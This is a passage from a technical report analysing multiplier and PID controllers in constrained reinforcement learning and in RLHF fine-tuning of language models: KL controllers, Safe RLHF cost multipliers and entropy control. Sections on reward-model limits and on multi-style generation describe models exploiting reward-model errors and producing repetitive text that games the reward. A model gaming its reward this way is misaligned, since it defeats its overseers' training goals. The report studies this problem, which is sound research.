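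Final return rose almost linearly with permitted cost in these tasks. Spoor and colleagues list this as a limitation because they expected a curved trade-off, but it may help explain the oscillations they saw. In the one-variable model, a linear trade-off means the curvature a is close to zero, which leaves a plain multiplier with almost no damping. The link is tentative because the plots describe agents at the end of training, while the model's curvature describes how an agent responds during training.

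The learning curves show some violations that damping cannot remove. Agents with the best fixed multiplier improved gradually and stayed relatively cautious. Agents with a learned multiplier first prioritised reward and then came back towards the limit, because λ started at only 0.001. By the net-violation identity, any update with an integral term must accumulate violations to raise λ from that value.

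For stability, they compared gradient ascent with PI control over longer runs and six seeds. They counted violations only after the cost had first reached the limit of 25, and recorded the best return among policies within the limit:

| Task | Violations, plain | Violations, PI | Best return, plain | Best return, PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% | 46.99 | 47.82 |
| Goal | 47.3% | limit never reached | 18.76 | none |
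| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% | 5.23 | 4.17 |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% | 3.04 | 3.63 |

The multiplier was steadier under PI control on all four tasks, but violations fell on only two. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control shifts the stability problem instead of solving it, because the gains need careful tuning.

Tuning is necessary, but this experiment is weak evidence about proportional control because both PI gains were again only 0.0001. Such a slow integral would produce the failure on the goal task, and it explains the steadiness of λ, since any multiplier that moves this slowly looks smooth. Starting the count when the cost first reaches the limit also favours a slow controller, because it leaves out the long initial violation.

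Spoor and colleagues also question whether violations during training should be the main target. A designer could let the agent violate the limit during training, then deploy the policy with the best recorded return under the limit from the whole run. That would suit training in a simulator, but the chosen policy's record may be partly due to lucky episodes. Testing the policy on new episodes would show how much luck contributed.

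### Equal tuning

None of these groups compared the updates on equal terms. Zhang and colleagues ran their own baselines at fixed settings on all twelve tasks, with K_P = 0.1 and K_I = K_D = 0.01 for PID control. They found that PID control is sensitive to K_D but did not use the better values in their baselines. On CarButton with PPO, raising K_D from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the average excess from 64.7 to 43.3 in what appear to be single runs. A PID controller with similarly large gains would be a fairer baseline for ADRC, because ADRC's observer gain can raise all three effective gains during training.

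These proportional gains are also small compared with those in the original work, where Stooke and colleagues mostly used 0.25 and 1. If the programs measure cost in the same units, the comparisons by Zhang, Spoor and their colleagues used gains 2.5 to 10,000 times smaller.

Changes in the benchmark also make results from different years harder to compare. For Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues adjusted the physical models of the Point and Car robots because they shook too much when moving, so a percentage measured in Safety Gym in 2020 does not apply directly to the newer benchmark. Safety-Gymnasium's comparison covers 16 algorithms, including those with plain and PID multipliers, in 54 environments, but final results are a weak test of damping. On DoggoGoal1, for example, both multipliers ended at zero cost, so PID control had no final violation to reduce.

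The best evidence on how the two updates compare under equal tuning is mixed. In the step-size sweeps by Stooke and colleagues, some PI settings on DoggoGoal2 outperformed every plain setting. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between PID and plain multipliers with TRPO "even after significant tuning efforts". However, it does not give the range or number of gain settings it searched, and the gains it lists for the car task are K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01, the same weak values as in the 2026 baselines. The sweeps are therefore the stronger evidence, and they suggest that a well-chosen proportional term can beat a well-tuned plain multiplier. But they come from the group that proposed the method, and no later comparison has repeated them with both updates tuned over a similar range.

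## Adaptive KL controllers and multipliers in language-model fine-tuning

Developers of language models run a similar feedback loop when they keep a model close to its starting point or limit how much harmful text it writes. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several responses to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model, which is the policy, to earn higher predicted scores.

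Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 this way to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles. The reward for a response y to a prompt x was

R = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and ρ is the starting model. The average of the logarithm over responses from π is the KL divergence, which measures how far π has moved from ρ. In the style tasks, a response had 24 tokens (words or parts of words). A KL of 6 then means that π gives its typical token about 28% more probability than ρ does.

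The KL penalty keeps the model's output close to text for which the reward model's scores are valid. It also acts as an entropy bonus and, in the style tasks, encourages coherent text.

A designer can set a target for the KL instead of choosing β directly. The Lagrangian is then the expected score minus β(KL − target), so β is a Lagrange multiplier, with KL as the cost and the target as the cost limit. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some experiments because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made the runs hard to compare.

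### Integral control of log β

Their controller computes the relative error

e = (KL − target)/target,

clips it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and then updates

β ← β(1 + K_β·e), with K_β = 0.1.

Ziegler and colleagues call this a "log-space proportional controller", and the change in ln β is indeed roughly proportional to the error. But adding up these changes gives

ln β_k ≈ ln β₀ + 0.1(e₀ + e₁ + … + e_{k−1}),

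which is integral control. A proportional controller would compute ln β from the current error alone and forget all earlier ones. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power-converter circuits, also uses the word "proportional" for an update that multiplies β by exp(α(KL − target)). This too is an integrator in ln β, with the step size α as its gain.

The table shows how β changes after one batch when the target is 6. The middle column uses the setting from *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), which reused the controller with K_β = 0.2. The last column applies the older rule from PPO, explained below, to the same numbers.

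| Measured KL | K_β = 0.1 | K_β = 0.2 | PPO's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.0% | −4.0% | −50% |
| 5 | −1.7% | −3.3% | 0 |
| 6.6 | +1.0% | +2.0% | 0 |
| 9 | +2.0% | +4.0% | 0 |
| 12 | +2.0% | +4.0% | +100% |

Because of the clipping, the 2019 controller responds to a KL of 12 exactly as it does to a KL of 9. At 2% per batch, β takes 35 batches to double, a small part of the about 1,950 batches in a style run (2 million responses in batches of 1,024).

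Clipping the error also makes windup more symmetric than it was for the robot, whose λ rose faster than it fell. Because β can rise or fall by at most 2% per batch, a long rise takes about as long to reverse as it took to build up.

But β can also wind down at the start of training. The model begins as an exact copy of ρ, so the KL is zero and the clipped error is −0.2. If the KL takes 100 batches to reach 80% of the target, β falls to 13% of its initial value and would need another 102 batches at the maximum rate of increase to recover. An ordinary multiplier stops falling at zero during a long safe period, but ln β can keep falling unless the designer sets a lower limit.

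### Why multiplicative updates suit an unknown reward scale

The right β depends on how widely the reward model's scores vary. For a fixed β, the best policy has a closed form, which Li and colleagues also use in their analysis of constrained RLHF:

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x)·exp(s·r(x, y))/Z, with s = 1/β.

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the logarithm of π/ρ and averaging over π gives

KL = s·E_π[r] − ln Z.

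Let μ and V be the mean and variance of the score over the starting model's responses to a prompt. When β is large, s is small, and to leading order

ln Z ≈ sμ + s²V/2 and E_π[r] ≈ μ + sV.

Substituting these leaves

KL ≈ s²V/2 = Var(r)/(2β²).

The formula is exact at every β if the scores are normally distributed. Solving it for β gives β* = √(V/(2·target)), or 0.29 for a variance of 1 and a target of 6. For other distributions, 0.29 is only a rough guide because it is not large compared with the spread of the scores.

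If a new reward model gives scores 100 times as large, β* also grows by a factor of 100. An additive update tuned for the old scale would take far too long to reach the new β*. A multiplicative update of 2% per batch covers a factor of 100 in about 233 batches, whether β starts at 0.003 or at 30. Ziegler and colleagues also normalised the reward model's scores to a variance of 1, which removes much of the problem. However, the variance across all prompts can still differ from the variance within one prompt, and the score distribution changes as the model moves away from ρ.

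The formula also shows how this loop can oscillate. Let v be the relative error in KL and z = ln(β/β*). Near the target, a fully trained policy has v ≈ −2z, because raising β by 1% lowers KL by 2%. Suppose the policy closes a fraction 1/T of the gap to this value in each batch. Within the clipping range,

v′ = −(v + 2z)/T and z′ = K_β·v,

which combine into

v″ + v′/T + (2K_β/T)v = 0.

The damping ratio is ζ = 1/(2√(2K_β·T)). At K_β = 0.1, a policy that adapts over T = 20 batches has a damping ratio of 0.25, so KL overshoots and oscillates. The formula contains neither β* nor the reward variance, so the same K_β gives the same damping at any reward scale, as long as T does not change. With an additive update, K_β/β* would replace K_β, and rewards 100 times smaller would lower the damping ratio by a factor of 10.

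Setting ln β to the accumulated error plus a true proportional term, K_P·v, raises the damping ratio to (1 + 2K_P)/(2√(2K_β·T)). In the example, K_P = 1.5 would bring the ratio to 1. Clipping the error also helps limit large swings because it lowers the effective gain when the error is large, but it has no effect within 20% of the target.

### PPO's doubling and halving rule

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes an earlier controller. It doubles β when the KL is more than 1.5 times the target, halves β when the KL is less than the target divided by 1.5, and otherwise leaves β unchanged. This KL compares the policy before and after a single update, so the rule limits the size of each step, but a model can still drift far from ρ over many updates.

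*KLip-PPO* (2026) describes PPO's adjustment of β as a dual gradient step towards the desired KL. The doubling rule moves β in the direction of that gradient, but by an amount that doesn't depend on the size of the error.

Changing β by a factor of 2 can make it oscillate. If each update fully optimises its penalised objective, the formula above applies with the previous policy in place of ρ, and doubling β cuts the KL to a quarter. But the upper limit of the band in which β stays the same is only 2.25 times the lower limit. With a target of 6, a KL of 10 would double β and bring the KL down to 2.5, which would halve β and return the KL to 10, and the cycle would repeat indefinitely. With a factor of 1.5 or less, a single update could not move the KL from one side of the band to the other.

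PPO takes only a limited number of gradient steps per update, so the KL probably responds less than this. The 2017 paper reports that the KL rarely ended far from the target, and that β adjusted quickly when it did. It also reports that the penalty performed worse than the better-known version of PPO, which clips the objective to discourage large policy changes.

*Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) still applies the rule after every iteration, with a target of 0.02, and keeps β between 0.01 and 5, a range of about nine doublings.

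### Evidence that KL controllers overshoot

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) trained PPO with an adaptive β that started at 0.05. Reward rose at first, then began to drop midway through the run. The paper attributes the drop to the model having moved so far from its starting point that the KL term came to dominate the reward. This is consistent with a controller that reacts late and then overcorrects, but the reward rose and fell only once, and the paper presents the result in support of a competing method. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward but also a much higher KL.

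The controller also does not guarantee a usable final KL. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control, searched over starting values of β from 0.2 to 0.4, and discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20. Higher KL values tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward. The starting β can matter in a short run, because a controller that changes β by 2% per batch takes 35 batches to raise it from 0.2 to 0.4. The 2017 PPO paper describes the starting β as unimportant because its own rule adjusts β quickly.

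*Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, uses a PID formula to keep the KL per token between 0.10 and 0.20. With e = KL − 0.15 and I as the running total of e, each step computes

β ← β(1 + 0.30e + 0.05I + 0.10(e − e_prev)).

Because the formula multiplies the old β, each term is integrated once more than its name suggests. The "proportional" term accumulates in ln β and so acts as an integral, and the "integral" term acts as a double integral. The "derivative" term sums to 0.10e, which is the only true proportional control. Its gain in units of relative error is 0.015, compared with the 1.5 needed in the example above.

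The double integral can cause severe windup. If the KL stays 0.05 above the target for 100 steps, I reaches its cap of 5 and raises β by 25% per step, while the "proportional" term adds only 1.5%. After the KL returns to the target, β keeps rising by 25% per step until the KL falls below the target and I starts to shrink.

*Pixelis* also smooths the KL with a weight of 0.9 on the old average, which adds a lag of nine steps. In the inverse-square model, this lag makes the swings grow at these gains even if the policy adapts immediately. The paper reports that the gains were chosen to keep overshoot below 10% in its own tests, so real training may contain damping that the inverse-square model lacks. It also claims less overshoot than purely proportional updates, but gives no figures for those updates alongside the claim.

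### A multiplier on harmful responses

Adding a limit on harmful text makes RLHF more like the robot's problem. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked labelers to judge helpfulness and harm separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harm judgments. The cost model gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. They then trained the language model to maximise average reward while keeping average cost at or below a limit.

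The multiplier update is

ln λ_{k+1} = ln λ_k + α·λ_k·J_C,

where α is a step size and J_C is the average cost minus the limit. (Elsewhere in this report, J_C is the cost itself.) This is gradient ascent on λJ_C with ln λ as the variable, which keeps λ positive without a projection. For small steps, λ changes by αλ²J_C, so the effective integral gain is

K_I = αλ².

The gain is small when λ is small and grows quickly as λ rises. With α = 0.01, a starting λ of 1 and a steady violation of 1, λ reaches about 2 after 50 updates and about 9 after 90. The ordinary update with K_I = 0.01 would reach only 1.9 after 90 updates. If the model responds slowly, windup is more severe than under the ordinary update.

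Under this rule, the damping ratio in the one-variable model is a/(2λ*√α). Multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies both a and λ* by the same constant, so the damping ratio doesn't change. The training program differs from this model because it also divides the policy's objective by 1 + λ.

Dai and colleagues also update the multiplier using a moving average of the cost rather than the latest value. As with filtering the constraint violation in robot training, averaging removes noise but also damping.

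Dividing by 1 + λ would weaken the KL penalty whenever λ rose, so they split the penalty equally between the reward and the cost. After the division, the KL coefficient is always β/2, or 0.05 with their fixed β of 0.1.

They ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and collected new preference data between rounds:

| Round | Limit on average cost | Starting λ | Step size, α |
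|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 |

Human labelers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. The multiplier does not account for all of this drop, which also reflects newly trained reward and cost models and new prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers.

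Dai and colleagues compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed cost weights, from 0.01 to 100, over one round of training. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 improved the model less than the learned multiplier did. Because the KL penalty makes the best policy unique at each λ, a fixed weight of exactly λ* should in theory reach the same solution. The learned multiplier's advantage may therefore come from how λ changed during training or from the gaps between the tested weights.

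This comparison doesn't measure damping. A plot of λ and the moving-average cost in the first round shows that λ shrinks once the model meets the limit, but there is no second multiplier rule to compare it with. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applied the same update and moving average to models that process images as well as text.

### Fixed penalties and other ways around the loop

Some later work avoids a changing multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts two costs from the reward with fixed weights and trains with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The paper notes that this solves the inner part of the Lagrangian problem, where λ is constant. That is correct, but the limits then have no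 effect on training, so the same weights would produce the same model under a strict limit or a loose one.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists other departures from *Safe RLHF*. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and SafeDPO turns the constrained problem into supervised learning. The 2026 paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text. None of this work tests a damped multiplier.

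### Limits on reward-model scores

Beyond some point, a higher score from the reward model no longer means better text, because the language model is exploiting the reward model's errors. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this problem when the reward combines several reward models. They found that correlations between the reward models strongly affect where this point lies for each one. They constrain each score and use the multipliers as changing weights to keep every reward model in the range where it is useful. They also propose a search that finds these points during a single run.

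*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) rebuilt the method with one reward model and reported a problem with the multiplier. It used the KL as the main objective and constrained the reward model's score. To find the threshold for that constraint, it first trained agents on the reward model without a KL penalty and compared their scores with those from a more trusted "gold" model.

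The original method passes each multiplier through a tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Because the multiplier can be positive or negative, it can push a score up or down towards its threshold. In the 2025 reimplementation, however, the tanh function made the multiplier respond slowly, so it stayed high for too long after the score met the constraint and low for too long after the score stopped meeting it.

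This lag comes from the shape of the tanh function. If λ = tanh(w), a small change in the stored number w changes λ by 1 − λ² times as much. At λ = 0.95 this factor is about 0.1, so λ responds a tenth as strongly as it does near zero. If the gradient also passes through tanh, the factor applies twice and the response falls to 1%. The reimplementation replaced tanh with a hard clip at −1 and 1, which lets λ leave either bound as soon as the error changes sign. The paper describes the lag and the fix but does not report how much the swings shrank.

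### Damping from the KL penalty

The KL penalty makes these problems easier than the two-state problem in which the best reply jumped between extremes. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) shows how much easier. It trains on stored responses and uses the closed-form best policy for each λ. With h as the score under constraint and η as the KL coefficient, raising λ by a small amount raises the average of h at the rate

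Var(h)/η,

where the variance is over the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. A strong penalty makes the policy respond gently. As η approaches zero, the response can become very steep, and the jumps return.

This rate limits the dual step size. If training finds the best policy before each multiplier update, an update with step size K_I multiplies the remaining error by about 1 − K_I·Var(h)/η. The error changes sign at every update when K_I exceeds η/Var(h), and it grows when K_I exceeds twice that value. Halving the KL coefficient therefore halves the largest safe step size if the variance stays the same.

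In an experiment with two candidate responses per prompt, the paper maximised a learned safety score while requiring an average helpfulness score of at least −0.6473. The starting policy fell short of this limit by 0.2394. After 1,000 iterations with η = 0.3, the violation was 0.0006 on the training data and zero on the test data, and the safety score had risen from −1.90 to −1.60. These figures are for the policy at the average multiplier λ. Averaging works well here because the formula turns an average λ directly into a policy. The figures show that the method meets the limit, but they don't measure how much λ moved during the iterations.

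### A test of optimistic updates

Li and colleagues, whose convergence proofs for language models were discussed earlier with the optimistic methods, also ran two experiments. The smaller one has one prompt and two responses, with rewards of 1 and 0. The constraint limits the first response to at most 30% of the time. The starting model already chooses it 30% of the time, so the starting model is the best policy. With a KL coefficient of 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6 for both players, the plain method kept oscillating and the optimistic method converged.

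Whether the plain method fails depends on the order of the updates. If it uses the same natural-gradient steps as the optimistic method, each simultaneous update near the solution multiplies the squared swings by about 1.046, so they grow. Updating the multiplier from the new policy instead lowers the factor to 0.97, and the swings die out. Simultaneous updates would also converge with a dual step below about 0.24. The example shows that optimistic updates can converge with badly chosen settings, but it doesn't show that plain updates must fail under a KL penalty.

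In the larger experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the Alpaca-7B model from *Safe RLHF* with the published reward and cost models and about 27,000 prompts. They chose settings to make the plain method unstable. The model's learning rate was about five times as large as in the first *Safe RLHF* round, and the dual step size of 0.5 was 50 times as large. The optimistic version met the safety constraint with competitive reward, while the plain version ended less safe. The optimistic version also did better on both reward and safety in a separate scoring of the models' responses.

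The method in the paper's theorem takes predictive steps for both the policy and the multiplier, but the program it describes takes them only for the multiplier. Standard PPO updates the policy, and the update to ln λ uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This is PI control of ln λ with equal gains, so the result is evidence for a proportional term as much as for optimism on both sides. The paper shows the results as curves and doesn't give a number for cumulative violation. A plain multiplier at its normal step size would be a fairer baseline for ordinary training.

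### PI control of entropy

Newer language models often train on mathematics or programming problems where a program can check the answer, so they need no reward model. A common failure in this training is that entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, falls too low. The model then keeps producing similar attempts and stops finding better ones. *EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses PI control to hold entropy at a target. The training losses given in the paper contain no KL penalty for distance from the starting model.

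Training on successful responses tends to lower entropy, and training on failed ones tends to raise it. Their controller multiplies the weight of successful responses by 1 + α and that of failed ones by 1 − α, where

α = K_P·(current entropy error) + K_I·(sum of earlier errors),

with K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.01. The error is the entropy minus its target of 0.1. If entropy drops to 0.05, the proportional term sets α to −0.05, so successes count 5% less and failures 5% more. In the final version, these changes apply only to tokens to which the model gives a probability above 95%, because they affect entropy most. Unlike the controllers for β, this one recomputes α from the errors at every step, so its proportional term really is proportional.

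Yang and colleagues prove that proportional control alone reaches the target in on-policy training, where the model trains only on its own latest responses. In off-policy training, which reuses responses from a slightly older version of the model, they find that only PI control removes the steady error. This is the same kind of error that proportional control left in the robot's cost. For example, if holding entropy steady requires α = −0.05, proportional control alone leaves entropy at half its target, whereas an integral term can produce this α once the accumulated error reaches −5.

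The on-policy theorem fits the paper's experiments less well. Entropy also kept falling in on-policy training without a controller, so something other than α was lowering it. Proportional control would then need a lasting error to offset that effect, as in the off-policy case.

The main experiments fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on mathematics. Each step used 512 prompts with eight responses each. These are the average accuracies over six test sets:

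| Training | Controller | Average accuracy | Solved in at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | None (GRPO) | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| On-policy | AEC, another entropy method | 56.9% | 75.2% |
| On-policy | PI | 58.7% | 77.0% |
| Off-policy | None (GRPO) | 49.3% | 69.4% |
| Off-policy | Proportional only | 52.2% | 72.2% |
| Off-policy | PI | 54.7% | 73.2% |

In on-policy training without a controller, entropy dropped sharply after about 1,000 steps and accuracy later suffered. AEC kept entropy above the target, and three other methods let it rise until training became unstable. PI control held entropy near the target. For the on-policy results, Yang and colleagues evaluated each model's best checkpoint, which probably understates the benefit of stability because it ignores any later deterioration.

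The off-policy rows compare PI control with proportional control, so they test the integral term. Adding it raised average accuracy by 2.5 points, with the largest gain on the AMC competition problems (from 67.8% to 75.3%) and almost none on the two AIME sets. For a multiplier, the open question is whether adding a proportional term reduces the swings of an integral controller. These experiments don't test that, because no run used integral control alone. Yang and colleagues also note that a designer has to choose the entropy target by hand, and that the method may bring little benefit where on-policy training already keeps entropy stable.
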